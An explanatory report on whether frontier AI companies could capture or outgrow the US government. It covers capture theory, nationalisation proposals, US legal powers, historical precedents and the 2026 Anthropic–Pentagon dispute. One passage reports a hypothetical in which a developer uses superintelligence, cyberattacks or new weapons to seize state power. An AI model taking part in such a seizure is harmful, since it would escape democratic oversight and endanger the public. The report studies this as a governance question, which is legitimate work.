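# Whether AI companies could outgrow or capture the states meant to control them

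## What does it mean for a company to capture or outgrow a state?

A small number of private companies, most of them based in the United States, build the most capable AI systems. Companies that train models at or near the highest level of capability reached so far, such as Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, are called "frontier developers". Public money drove the research behind earlier strategic technologies such as nuclear physics, space exploration and the internet. By contrast, the US government put roughly $3.3 billion into non-defence AI research in the 2025 fiscal year, while American private investment in AI passed $109 billion in 2024, according to Segal's *The AI Balance of Power*, an analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank.

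People who follow AI disagree about whether governments or companies will end up in charge of it. Many expect governments to take over as AI becomes decisive for security and wealth, since states seldom leave something that important in private hands. Others expect the companies to keep the upper hand, because officials increasingly rely on the technology but understand it less well than its makers do. Segal describes the leading developers as indispensable partners for states and as geopolitical powers in their own right. He sees no stable balance between companies and the government in the United States, and little doubt that the Communist Party is in command in China.

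"Power over the state" can mean several things, including capturing it and outgrowing it. Regulatory capture occurs when an industry's influence leads public decisions to serve it at the public's expense. For example, taxi owners might persuade a town council to issue no new licences, so that residents wait longer and pay more. The council still regulates taxis, but in the owners' interest. A company outgrows a state when it gains enough wealth, capability or force to refuse the state's orders and bear the consequences. A mining company in a poor, thinly policed country would have outgrown the state if it lost its licence, ignored the order to close and kept digging under the protection of its own armed guards.

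Most business influence is more ordinary than capturing or outgrowing a state. Leverage is the ability to change another party's decision because refusing would hurt that party more than agreeing. A cook who asks for a raise on the morning of a wedding banquet has leverage, but loses it once the banquet is over. Structural power is influence that a company has without lobbying, because officials fear the harm if it invests less, leaves or fails. A mayor who drops a business tax because the town's only factory might close is responding to structural power, even if nobody from the factory asked for the change. How well a government can resist depends a good deal on state capacity, its practical ability to understand an activity, make decisions about it and enforce them. A city with strict hygiene rules but only two inspectors for three thousand restaurants has very little capacity to enforce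 those rules.

### How a small group beats a large one

The standard theory of capture comes from the University of Chicago economist George Stigler, who argued in *The theory of economic regulation* (1971) that an industry as a rule acquires its own regulation, which is "designed and operated primarily for its benefit". Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”* that he never used the phrase "regulatory capture" in the article, though readers have identified him with the idea ever since.

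Stigler began with the power to coerce, which only a state has. A state can tax, forbid and compel. An industry may want to use this power for four purposes: to collect a subsidy, keep out new rivals, suppress substitutes (as butter producers would like to do with margarine) or fix prices. Keeping out rivals is often worth more to an industry than a cash subsidy, which attracts newcomers who take a share of it. Stigler's example was the US quota on imported oil. By his figures, the quota cost consumers $5 billion or more a year in higher prices, while $2.5 billion in cash would have benefited the industry as much.

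Voters put up with this partly because each of them loses little. Spread over some 200 million Americans, $5 billion comes to about $25 each a year, too little for most people to bother learning about oil policy, let alone organising against it. They also never vote on oil alone. They choose a representative every few years, on all questions at once, and Stigler thought that no politician could hold office on the combined support of everyone who opposes oil quotas, farm subsidies and unnecessary navy shipyards. The companies that gain are few, and each has a great deal at stake. A compact group also finds it easier to make its members pay their share of a campaign, a point Stigler took from the economist Mancur Olson, according to the economics publication ProMarket (2021). The industry can then offer a political party the votes and resources it needs. If a representative refuses, the industry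 can work to elect a more obliging one.

Stigler's evidence was weaker than his reasoning. His best case was the weight limits that American states set for trucks in the early 1930s, when railroads wanted to limit competition from trucks. States allowed heavier trucks where farmers owned many of them, where roads were good, and where longer rail journeys gave railroads less to fear from trucks. These three factors accounted for about half of the variation between states in the limits for four-wheel trucks, but only a quarter for six-wheel trucks. He conceded that his results on occupational licensing were not robust. He also acknowledged that large industries do not get everything they want, but his most famous line omits this qualification. A retrospective in ProMarket lists that overclaiming first among the article's five weaknesses.

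Dickinson (2026) applies the same logic to AI in *Law Proofing the Future*. He argues that badly designed restrictions on technology have concentrated benefits and diffuse costs, so the largest technology companies will probably shape the rules meant to constrain them. Frontier developers fit the theory's description of a compact group with much to gain, but its account of the public fits less well. Stigler expects the public to stay quiet because each person loses little, but people who fear for their jobs or their safety have more than $25 at stake. Organised opponents may also matter. In Stigler's data, veterinarians were the only occupation with a well-defined set of customers, livestock farmers, and states with more livestock were slower to license them.

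### What would prove capture

After the financial crisis of 2007–2009, commentators across the political spectrum blamed captured regulators. Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, thought that most such claims rested on good stories but little evidence, and they proposed a three-part test. Anyone who alleges capture should first define the public interest specifically enough that someone else could show the definition to be wrong. They should then show that policy shifted away from that interest and towards the industry's, and that the industry intended the shift and did enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of it.

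Under this test, the fact that an industry got what it wanted is only weak evidence of capture, because nearly every rule leaves somebody better off. The US requirement that drug makers prove new medicines safe and effective and the Dodd-Frank banking reforms of 2010 both impose high fixed costs that large firms bear more easily than small ones, and many smaller banks left the business after Dodd-Frank. According to *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022), a post on the blog Conversable Economist, the economist Sam Peltzman uses these cases to show that rules that do good on balance can still weaken competition. Big companies would have gained in the same way even if legislators had cared only about patients and depositors. A licensing rule that only the richest AI developers could afford would therefore justify suspicion and further investigation, but it would not prove capture.

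Even a document that seems to admit capture may not prove it. In 1892 Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer, advised a railroad president not to seek the abolition of the Interstate Commerce Commission, the agency that supervised railroads. He wrote that such a body would increasingly take "the business and railroad view of things" as it grew older. Scholars have quoted the letter for decades as proof of capture. Carpenter and Moss object that it records only an interested man's prediction, not anything the commission did. They are almost as strict about the Civil Aeronautics Board, which admitted no new major airline between its creation in 1938 and the time Stigler wrote. They consider it probably the closest American case to a full demonstration of capture, but still find proof that the airlines' own efforts produced the policy elusive.

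Carpenter and Moss accept that a test this strict will miss some real capture. Companies do not often write down an intention to harm the public. The first part of the test is also hard to apply to AI, since people disagree about what the public interest requires. In 17 expert interviews for *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024), Wei, Ezell and colleagues heard 14 different goals for AI regulation. Carpenter, writing in ProMarket, suggests statutes as one workable measure of the public interest, so that capture means bending policy away from what the legislature enacted. This works for an agency that neglects its own law, but it is of little use where the legislature has passed no law or the industry helped to write the one it passed.

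Stigler had in mind industries that acquire rules, but companies can also work to weaken rules or their enforcement, which Carpenter and Moss call corrosive capture. The absence of an AI law could therefore be a sign of capture, just as a burdensome law could, provided the other parts of the test hold. Capture also comes in degrees. When it is weak, regulation still does more good than having none, but when it is strong, the public would be better off scrapping the regulation or replacing it entirely. A safety law that developers have softened may therefore still be worth having.

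### Power without lobbying

Sometimes a company gets its way without campaigning, which leaves no act or intention for an investigator to find. The political scientist Charles Lindblom called this the privileged position of business in *Politics and Markets* (1977). Blokland's *Politics is no Match for Business* sets out the argument. Companies decide where to build, what to invest in and how many people to employ. A government can fall if jobs disappear or prices soar, but in a market economy it cannot order companies to perform and can only make it attractive for them to do so. An official who understands this will therefore look after business and, in Lindblom's words, "does not have to be bribed, duped, or pressured to do so."

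Blokland's own example is the car factory that Tesla built in Brandenburg, a German state of about two and a half million people. The plant was expected to create 12,000 jobs at first, and other German states wanted it too. Brandenburg's leaders had to arrange new zoning plans, access roads, a water supply and a railway station two kilometres from the old one, among other things. The economy minister posted admiring photographs of the site. Despite this political support, Tesla still had to comply with planning law. It had planned to start production in July 2021, but at the start of 2022 it had only provisional permits, because environmental tests and residents' appeals had to be completed first. The factory opened in March 2022.

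Structural power has limits, then, and does not explain every concession. A 1978 review of Lindblom's book in The New York Review of Books noted that businessmen do not always win the concessions they seek, even if governments cannot risk displeasing them radically. Mitchell's *Conspicuous Corporation* starts from Lindblom and examines when business power breaks down, including cases in which American business failed to get the policy it wanted. Lindblom believed in 1977 that governments had been slowly gaining authority over business for decades. Blokland thinks that deregulation and privatisation then reversed the trend.

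A company's power over a state seems to depend most on what it can credibly withhold. It can threaten to build a planned factory in another state, but it usually cannot move a finished one. This power is hard to observe, because an official who drops a rule out of fear looks from outside just like one who has concluded that the rule was a bad idea. Internal records of officials' reasons would help tell the two apart, as would comparing companies that could leave with companies that could not.

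### Four outcomes and how to recognise them

Companies with this kind of influence still need the state. The taxi owners want somebody to fine unlicensed drivers, and the oil companies wanted customs officers to enforce the quota. A captured government keeps its power but uses it for private interests, whereas a company that had outgrown the state would be beyond the government's control. Segal suggests this could happen if a developer achieved superintelligence, a hypothetical AI that surpasses humans in every field, and used cyberattacks or new weapons to seize power. He also quotes the political analyst Ian Bremmer's claim that technology companies already exercise a form of sovereignty over digital space, though setting the rules of a digital service falls short of defying a government.

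It helps to separate four outcomes by the evidence that each would leave.

A state controls a company when the company carries out an order that it fought and that seriously harms its interests. Willing compliance is weak evidence of control, because the company might have done the same thing unasked.

The company bends the state's decisions when officials keep their formal authority but use it as the company wishes, at the public's expense. Evidence that passes Carpenter and Moss's test would establish this, as would records of officials giving up a measure they believed in because they feared losing an investor or a supplier. Those records would not meet the test's requirement of intent, but the lack of intent would not make the public any better off.

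A company can defy the state if it refuses a lawful order and carries on even after officials apply the penalties they have. A threat to move abroad does not meet this standard. A victory in court does not meet it either, because a company that asks a judge to strike down an order has accepted that the judge may uphold it.

Officials and companies may also rule together. Lindblom came close to describing this when he wrote of two groups of leaders, in government and business, who must collaborate. They would settle large decisions through private bargaining, with both sides giving up things they wanted. They might quarrel, but not over the arrangement itself, which would harm outsiders such as voters and smaller competitors. Joint rule resembles capture, but it can be distinguished by whether officials also obtain things that the company would have refused if it could.

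A company may obey a state on one question and dominate it on another, and its influence can vary greatly between parts of the state. Wei and colleagues list legislatures, agencies, courts and White House offices as separate targets of industry influence, and these bodies often disagree. A company can also use its influence over one of them to defeat another. In the 1990s and early 2000s, two federal banking regulators, the Office of Thrift Supervision and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, ruled that state mortgage laws did not apply to the federally chartered lenders they oversaw. Carpenter and Moss mention the rulings among the ways regulation has plausibly been weakened. If the lenders did bring about the rulings, they avoided state laws by capturing two federal agencies, without having to win over any state legislature.

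## Why do many people expect governments to take control of advanced AI?

In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published *Situational Awareness*, a series of essays that introduced a wide audience to the idea of a state takeover of AI. One of them, *IV. The Project*, predicted "some form of government AGI project" by 2027 or 2028. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that matches or exceeds people at every kind of mental work. Aschenbrenner compared letting a San Francisco start-up develop superintelligence to letting Uber improvise the atomic bomb, and he thought it absurd that the US government would allow it.

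He expected something like the Pentagon's relationship with Boeing or Lockheed Martin rather than literal nationalisation, though he did not rule that out. The AI labs, the cloud companies and the government might form a joint venture, with the labs merging more or less "voluntarily". Congress would pay trillions for chips and power, and a few hundred core researchers would move to a secure site. In his view, start-ups could not protect a model from Chinese spies, commercial rivals would rush past safety problems, and only a state could impose limits on other states. He also thought a weapon this powerful should answer to an elected government rather than a chief executive. But he insisted that his main claim was a forecast: "If a lab developed literal superintelligence tomorrow, of course the Feds would step in."

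Aschenbrenner expected the US government to act late on advanced AI, but he thought a frightening demonstration, such as a model helping a novice make a bioweapon, could push it to act quickly. He compared this to Covid, which he recalled almost nobody taking seriously in late February 2020. Within weeks, the country had shut down and Congress had appropriated more than a tenth of GDP.

His forecast assumes that AI will become decisive for national security, that officials will notice in time, and that a state can make a company obey if it decides to act.

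Some official bodies already accept a version of the security argument. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, recounts that the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, called in 2024 for a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI. She also cites a finding by the research organisation RAND that, without government help, companies may be unable to stop determined foreign states from stealing their models. According to *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), agents of the Chinese Communist Party have almost certainly already penetrated every leading American lab.

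But military importance has not usually led to public ownership. *An AI Manhattan Project is Not Inevitable* gives the examples of electricity, explosives, steel and computing. Armies cannot fight without them, yet private companies mostly supply them, and the government is one customer among many. The disagreement is about how much a short lead is worth. A country whose steel industry is a year behind can still build good tanks, but Aschenbrenner believes that a lead of a few months in superintelligence could decide a war. If he is wrong, the government could buy AI as it buys electricity. *Against Aschenbrenner* objects that his forecast helps create the dangerous rivalry he claims to describe. That is a reason to dislike the forecast, but it is hardly evidence against it, because persuading officials makes the forecast more likely to come true.

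The premise about timing is harder to assess, partly because people disagree about whether officials understand the technology well enough to know when to act. The response to Covid supports Aschenbrenner's view that governments can move quickly once they are frightened, but it also shows that they may not become frightened until much of the damage is unavoidable.

The argument that states can enforce their will is stronger. Governments have courts, police, armies and territory, and AI developers need a lot of equipment that has to be located in some country. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, notes that between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide make each of the controlled goods used in nuclear technology, whereas many steps in the AI supply chain depend on one to three companies. By 2030 the largest training run could need a data centre drawing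 five gigawatts, as much as a city of a million people. Nobody could hide such a building or move it abroad quickly. Officials might still hesitate to switch it off if hospitals, banks and the armed forces were using it.

### Proposals for public ownership

By 2026 some industry leaders were openly discussing a government takeover. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that "it might be better if building AGI were a government project", according to Slashdot's *AI CEOs Worry the Government Will Nationalize AI*. The head of Palantir, a defence software company, warned that an industry that both threatens white-collar jobs and lets down the military is inviting nationalisation.

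Politicians were more interested in the money. Senator Bernie Sanders planned a bill to impose a 50 per cent tax on the stock of the largest AI companies, payable in shares, which a public fund would hold, according to Tom's Hardware's *Bernie Sanders pushes for 50% public ownership of American AI companies*. President Trump did not dismiss the idea. Dolan's *Automatic for the people* (June 2026) described reports that officials had held early talks with AI companies, including Altman's, about voluntarily ceding shares to the government. Trump told reporters that the arrangement would be almost "a partnership with the American public". In August 2025 his administration had already taken 10 per cent of the chipmaker Intel, a stake that had since grown in value from $10 billion to about $50 billion.

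Other writers would wait for the companies to fail before nationalising them. Jacobin's *The Case for Nationalizing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) argues that any public bailout should end in public ownership, unlike the rescues of 2008. Schneier on Security's *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* (2026) proposes turning bankrupt developers into national laboratories. The journalist Ackerman (2026), in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, wants to nationalise them now because he regards AI as a weapon of mass destruction that oligarchs should not own. Belfield prefers a partnership between companies and a US-led group of allied states, which would carry out the largest training runs at heavily guarded sites. OODA Loop, a trade publication that opposes nationalisation, describes another model in which the federal government owns the infrastructure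 and private companies operate it.

These plans would give the state very different amounts of power. A public fund with half the votes could replace a company's directors. A small stake without votes would mostly give the Treasury a share of the profits, and so a reason to dislike any rule that lowers them. Kalash (2026), in *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?*, argues that the nationalisation of AI has already begun through equity stakes, subsidies, procurement and export controls, and mentions reports that OpenAI had discussed giving the government a 5 per cent stake. But he expects that a limited public stake could give the companies political cover. Such a deal looks more like joint rule by officials and executives than state control.

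The plans also have powerful opponents. Adam Thierer argued against any government control in *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (R Street Institute, 2026). Michael Bloomberg said that Trump's ownership plan would make George Orwell blush (Roytburg, 2026, *Billionaire Mike Bloomberg warns Trump's AI ownership plan would make 'George Orwell*).

### What US law allows

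The government could put heavy pressure on a developer using its existing legal powers, which differ a good deal in speed and reach.

Through export controls, the Commerce Department decides which chips, software and technical data may leave the country, and it can issue rules that take effect immediately. On 16 November 2026 it issued an interim rule against a loophole that had let Chinese developers rent restricted chips in overseas data centres. A week later it put seven Southeast Asian companies on its Entity List, which restricts what suppliers may ship to them (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). These controls can cut a developer off from its foreign customers but cannot make it do anything for the government at home. Officials can also relax them to suit a company. After months of lobbying by Nvidia's chief executive, the administration agreed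 in December 2025 to let the company sell its H200 chips to approved Chinese buyers. By May 2026 the department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for China, though none had shipped.

Congress passed the Defense Production Act in 1950 to mobilise industry for the Korean War. Title I lets the president require companies to accept federal contracts and put them ahead of other work (Congressional Research Service, *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026*, 2026). An official does this by attaching a priority rating and a delivery date to an order, which can be quick. Agencies with delegated authority can do this themselves, according to GAO (2025), Congress's audit office. Title VII lets rival companies coordinate under voluntary agreements that might otherwise violate antitrust law (The Conference Board, *Reauthorization of Defense Production Act*). Aschenbrenner's merger of the labs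 would need legal protection of this kind.

It is unclear how much further the Act goes. Hastings-Woodhouse notes that it also lets the president control how essential materials and services are distributed. A president might reserve so much computing power for a government project that nobody else could train a frontier model. She adds that lawyers would contest this, especially if Congress and the courts had not approved it. Under the Act's regulations, a company may also decline an order for something it does not supply, so a developer asked for a model without safeguards could reply that it does not sell one. The Act came up in February 2026, when the Pentagon gave Anthropic an ultimatum (Grantham-Philips, 2026, *What to know about Defense Protection Act and the Pentagon's Anthropic ultimatum*). Wilful disobedience carries a fine of up to $10,000 or up to a year in prison. The prison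 term would concern a developer's executives more, since the fine is negligible for a company of that size.

Congress has to keep renewing the Defense Production Act, and a stopgap law extended expiring authorities for defence production in September 2026, according to The Trucker's *Surface transportation among projects funded by new CR signed by Trump* (2026). Grabow's *The Defense Production Act* (2026), written for the libertarian Cato Institute, criticises presidents of both parties for using the Act to subsidise favoured industries under an ever wider definition of national defence. In October 2026 Trump found that petroleum production was essential to national defence and waived some of the Act's requirements to expand it, according to Akin's *Presidential Determination Pursuant To Section 303 Of The Defense Production Act* (2026). A president could probably do the same for AI.

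Under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977, the US president can declare an emergency over a threat that comes largely from abroad and, on the same day, freeze property in which foreigners have an interest and block transactions with them. Such orders would immediately affect a developer with foreign investors. But the law gives the president no general authority over domestic property, and it exempts information and informational materials. Federal judges relied on that exemption in 2020 when they blocked Trump's restrictions on TikTok.

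An agency can stop buying from a company, often within days. It can also be barred from using a supplier's products in specified government systems and contracts by a supply-chain-risk designation, which is a formal finding. The government used both procurement law and export controls against Anthropic in 2026. The harm to a company depends on how much federal business it loses. In July 2025 the Pentagon gave four frontier developers contracts worth up to $200 million each, which a large company with plenty of private customers could do without. Courts can also review a designation.

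Under antitrust law, the Justice Department, the Federal Trade Commission and the states can sue a monopolist, and a judge can order it to change its conduct or split up. This is among the slowest of the government's powers. The Justice Department sued Google over its search business in October 2020. A judge ruled in August 2024 that Google had broken the law, but in September 2025 declined to make it sell its Chrome browser. The government must also prove harm to competition, so antitrust law does little to restrain a developer that competes fairly but endangers the public.

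Only Congress can levy a tax, but the tax can be very large, and a special budget procedure lets the Senate pass it with a simple majority. A tax paid in shares would be challenged in court. The Washington Examiner's *Don't fall for Bernie Sanders's authoritarian AI power grab* calls the Sanders plan confiscation and cites the constitutional rule that the government must pay just compensation for property it takes. Half the equity of the top seven AI companies was worth about $2.5 trillion at the time. If judges agreed, the Treasury would owe the shareholders roughly what the shares were worth.

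A government takeover of private companies can work when Congress has clearly authorized it. President Wilson took control of the railways in December 1917 under a law passed the year before, and the government returned them in 1920. In April 1952, when a strike threatened the supply of steel for the Korean War, President Truman ordered his commerce secretary to take over most of the country's steel mills. The companies sued, and within two months the Supreme Court ruled by six votes to three that he lacked the authority. The Defense Production Act then included a power to requisition property, but the government had considered the procedure too cumbersome for the emergency. Congress let that power lapse on 30 June 1953, according to testimony by Levin (2025) for the Congressional Research Service. A conscription law of 1948 still lets the president take over a plant that refuses certain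 military orders, in return for fair compensation, but it is uncertain whether this would cover an AI company.

The president can hurt a company very quickly, mainly by cutting it off from customers, capital or government work, but would almost certainly need an Act of Congress to run or own it. After the November 2026 elections, passing one would require agreement between Trump and the Democrats, who won majorities in both the House and the Senate.

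### The East India Company

No private company has come closer to being a state than the East India Company. Queen Elizabeth I chartered it in 1600 and gave it a monopoly on English trade east of the Cape of Good Hope. For a century and a half it was mainly a trading business. In 1757 its troops defeated the ruler of Bengal at Plassey, and in 1765 the Mughal emperor granted it the right to collect taxes in Bengal and neighbouring provinces, which had perhaps 20 million people or more. By 1803 its army had about 200,000 men, by a common estimate twice as many as Britain's own.

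The company also had political influence in London. In 1695 a parliamentary inquiry found that it had paid bribes to secure its charter. Members of Parliament owned its stock, and men who had made fortunes in India bought seats. In 1767 it fended off a challenge to its new territories by agreeing to pay the government £400,000 a year, so the Treasury came to depend on its profits too.

The East India Company kept collecting taxes in Bengal during the famine of 1769 and 1770, which killed between one million and ten million people. In 1772 a banking crisis spread through Europe, and the company could not pay its debts. It turned first to the Bank of England and then to the government, which lent it £1.4 million in 1773.

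Parliament attached conditions through the Regulating Act of 1773, which created a governor-general and a council of four to rule Bengal, set up a supreme court in Calcutta, and required the East India Company's directors to show ministers their correspondence from India. The arrangement worked badly because the council could outvote the governor-general and did so for years. In 1783 the politician Charles James Fox proposed handing the company's affairs to commissioners chosen by Parliament. The company campaigned against his bill, King George III pressed the House of Lords to reject it, and the government fell. William Pitt's milder India Act of 1784 set up a Board of Control in London with authority over the company's political and military decisions, but let the directors keep their trade and the right to fill thousands of lucrative posts.

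After 1784 the state gained more control over the company each time its charter came up for renewal. The company lost its monopoly on most trade with India in 1813 and gave up trading altogether in 1833, although it continued to govern. As part of that bargain, Indian taxpayers paid its shareholders a dividend of 10.5 per cent a year. Parliament transferred the company's territories and army to the Crown only after the company's own Indian soldiers rebelled in May 1857 and set off a long and very bloody war. The transfer came in 1858, 86 years after the company had begged for a rescue.

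The East India Company swayed the British state's decisions for decades but never outgrew the state. Even with a huge army, it relied on the Royal Navy, periodic charter renewals and, in 1773, public money. The rescue gave Parliament its first real control over the company, which partly supports writers who expect an AI bailout to bring public control. It also suggests that this control may be weak at first, because ministers who had just saved the company did not want it to fail, and the state eventually prevailed much too late for people in Bengal.

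### The Manhattan Project

Aschenbrenner had the atomic bomb in mind as a precedent, and even then officials were slow to act. Albert Einstein warned President Roosevelt about the bomb in a 1939 letter, and the government formed a committee. According to *Situational Awareness*, the physicist Enrico Fermi waited months for a $6,000 grant, and the committee at first ignored a 1941 British finding that a bomb was feasible. The full effort began in December 1941, and the army took charge the following year. The project had cost about $2 billion by the end of the war and employed some 130,000 people at its peak.

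Companies did much of the work on the first American atomic bombs, but the government owned the plants, the material and the bombs. DuPont, for example, built and ran the plutonium works at Hanford, in Washington state, for its costs plus a fee of one dollar. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 wrote government ownership into law, giving a civilian commission all fissile material and the plants that made it in quantity. The act also made nearly all information about nuclear weapons secret from the moment anyone produced it. Private companies could not own a reactor until Congress loosened the law in 1954.

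The atomic bomb is the clearest case of a state taking full command of a decisive technology, but the US government had paid for the project and owned it from the start. In 1946 it therefore had no shareholders to compensate, no customers to cut off and no powerful industry lobby to overcome. Private investors, by contrast, have paid for most of AI's development. Aschenbrenner concedes that his own scheme would be "unprecedentedly privatized" for a weapon of mass destruction. The B-29 bomber, which he mentions in passing, may be a better precedent, because the government got the weapon it wanted without owning Boeing, which developed it with the military. The B-29 cost more to develop than the atomic bomb, and Boeing later used what it had learned from its bombers to build airliners.

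### Standard Oil and AT&T

Standard Oil controlled about 90 per cent of American oil refining by around 1880. Congress passed the Sherman Act against monopolies in 1890, and Ohio's supreme court ordered the Standard Oil trust to dissolve in 1892. The company reorganised under the friendlier laws of New Jersey. The federal government did not sue until 1906, and the Supreme Court upheld the break-up into 34 companies in 1911. By then competitors had cut Standard's share of refining to about two-thirds. Its founder, John D. Rockefeller, kept his shares in the successor companies and became richer.

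The telephone company AT&T resisted a breakup for longer, partly because the armed forces needed it. The Justice Department sued in 1949 to separate AT&T from its equipment maker, Western Electric, which was doing important military work. The Defense Department took the company's side, and a 1956 settlement let AT&T keep Western Electric. The Justice Department sued again in 1974. In 1981 Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger urged it to drop the case, arguing that the country's defence depended on a single network, but this time the prosecutors persisted. AT&T agreed in 1982 to give up its local telephone companies and did so on 1 January 1984.

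Both companies were among the richest in the country and fought hard, but they obeyed in the end, so these cases meet a demanding standard for state control. The AT&T case also counts against Aschenbrenner's premise that a technology's military importance will lead the state to intervene, because AT&T's military importance gave it a powerful ally inside the government.

### How far the precedents apply to AI

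The state prevailed in each case, though the companies' wealth helped them delay it. The delay was short for the bomb, which was developed during a world war and had no private owner to resist the state. Standard Oil was broken up 21 years after the Sherman Act, and the delays were longer still for AT&T and the East India Company. But these are famous cases, picked because the state eventually acted. A fairer sample would include steel, electricity and the other vital industries that Washington never took over.

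AI companies differ from the East India Company in ways that should make them easier to control. The East India Company had an army months away from London by sea, whereas the biggest American AI developers have no army, and their headquarters, most of their staff and many of their data centres are within reach of US law enforcement.

Other differences favour the companies. Parliament could demand concessions from the East India Company by threatening not to renew its charter, which expired about every twenty years, but an AI developer has no such charter. The US Atomic Energy Commission, created in 1946, could lock up the country's fissile material. A trained model is a computer file that someone can copy, so the main things a government can guard are chips and data centres. Breaking up a company would not make a dangerous model less dangerous, and might leave several companies with a copy.

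Whether a government could take control in time depends mostly on how fast AI progresses. Oil refining in 1911 and telephone service in 1984 were still recognisably the businesses that prosecutors had first complained about, so breaking up Standard Oil and AT&T late could still do some good. If Aschenbrenner is right that a few months' lead in AI could be decisive, a government that took even two years to act, as the US did between Einstein's letter and the full bomb programme, might find that the company it meant to control no longer had to obey. If progress is slower, the government would have time for repeated, blundering attempts like those that eventually worked on the East India Company.

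## Who prevailed when the US government and AI companies clashed in 2026?

In 2026 the US government twice used national security powers against Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. In February and March the Pentagon barred it from supplying the military because it would not lift two limits on what the armed forces could do with Claude. In June the Commerce Department ordered it to keep its two newest models away from foreigners. Anthropic fought the Pentagon in two courts, winning in one and losing in the other, but it obeyed the Commerce Department's order the day it was issued.

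### From a $200 million contract to a ban

Anthropic and the US government were on good terms at first. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, gave the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, who later heard one of the company's lawsuits, recounted this history in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Defence officials had cleared Anthropic for top secret work after 18 months of vetting. The company was the first frontier developer to put models on the government's classified networks, according to the National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*.

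The military used Claude under looser terms than the public did. Anthropic allowed the military to use it for analysing foreign intelligence and for offensive cyber operations, but not for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare, in which a machine selects and attacks targets by itself. The contract set these limits, but Anthropic could not see what the Pentagon asked Claude to do and had no technical way to enforce them.

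In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop its restrictions and permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept the two on surveillance and autonomous weapons. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough to decide whom to kill, and that AI enables forms of surveillance that legislators had not foreseen. For three months he exchanged draft contract language with Emil Michael, an under secretary at the Pentagon. He also offered to help the Pentagon switch to another supplier if they could not agree.

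Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth took a harder line, instructing his department on 9 January to put an "any lawful use" clause into every contract for AI services. He met Amodei on 24 February. According to Anthropic's head of policy, whose account the government did not dispute, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and said he had many other vendors, who would never hold a veto over his department. Anthropic had until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept. If it refused, Hegseth would designate it a supply-chain risk, or he might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the limits. It is hard to see how both threats could be sincere, since one implied that Claude was too dangerous to use and the other that it was too important to do without.

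Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next day, more than an hour before the deadline, President Trump announced on social media that every federal agency must stop using Anthropic's technology immediately, though he gave the Pentagon and some others six months to phase it out. Hegseth then posted that no company doing business with the military could do business with Anthropic. The government's personnel office blocked Claude that day, and the Treasury had removed it by the end of the following week. Within hours of Trump's announcement, OpenAI announced its own deal to supply the Pentagon.

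On 3 March Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two different laws. In the case that Lin heard, the government's whole rationale was a four-page memo that Michael had written on 2 March, after both social media posts. In it, he warned that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. On 4 March Michael emailed Amodei about the latest contract draft, writing that they were "very close".

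Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to seize a veto over military operations. Anthropic replied that it had never objected to a particular operation and that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions. Michael cited an occasion when an Anthropic executive had questioned Claude's use in an overseas operation. Press reports that Anthropic submitted to the court identified the operation as the January capture of the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro, according to RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026). Before the ban, Amodei had told the Pentagon that the company did not object to that use.

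The America First Policy Institute (AFPI), a think tank aligned with Trump, made a more careful argument for the government. It accepted that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but not that it may embed itself in military systems while keeping a "private veto" over lawful operations. This argument is persuasive if the military has no other supplier. If it does have others, a supplier that refuses certain terms has only turned down a sale. Hegseth himself said he had plenty of alternatives, which suggests that Anthropic had little leverage over him.

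### Why two courts disagreed

Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March because the two designations were made under laws with different procedures, as Mondaq's *Two Courts, Two Postures* explains. Congress requires challenges to designations under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 to go straight to the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington. Anthropic challenged the other designation, made under an older military procurement law called section 3252, in Lin's court in San Francisco, along with the orders that Trump and Hegseth had posted.

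Lin suspended all three measures on 26 March and ruled against the government on 27 August. She found that officials had punished Anthropic for its public criticism, in breach of the First Amendment, and had given it no chance to respond beforehand. By then the government no longer defended Michael's main warning. Anthropic's executives had testified, without being contradicted, that the company cannot reach, alter or switch off a model once the Pentagon has installed it. The government also conceded that Hegseth had no legal authority to bar military contractors from doing any business with Anthropic, although he had never withdrawn the order. But Lin rejected Anthropic's argument that Trump had violated the separation of powers, and she stressed that the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier.

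On 25 September two of the three D.C. Circuit judges who heard the Washington case ruled the other way in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Their ruling depended largely on how Congress had defined a supply-chain risk in each law. Section 3252 covers the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage a system, maliciously introduce an unwanted function or "otherwise subvert" it. The 2018 Act covers "any person" who may do such things or "otherwise manipulate" a product. Judge Gregory Katsas reasoned for the majority that a company manipulates how a model works when it trains the model to refuse certain tasks. He did not doubt that Anthropic did this "with noble intentions", as RedState reports, but he thought its motives were irrelevant under the 2018 Act. On this reading Anthropic could be a supply-chain risk under the 2018 Act without being an adversary under section 3252.

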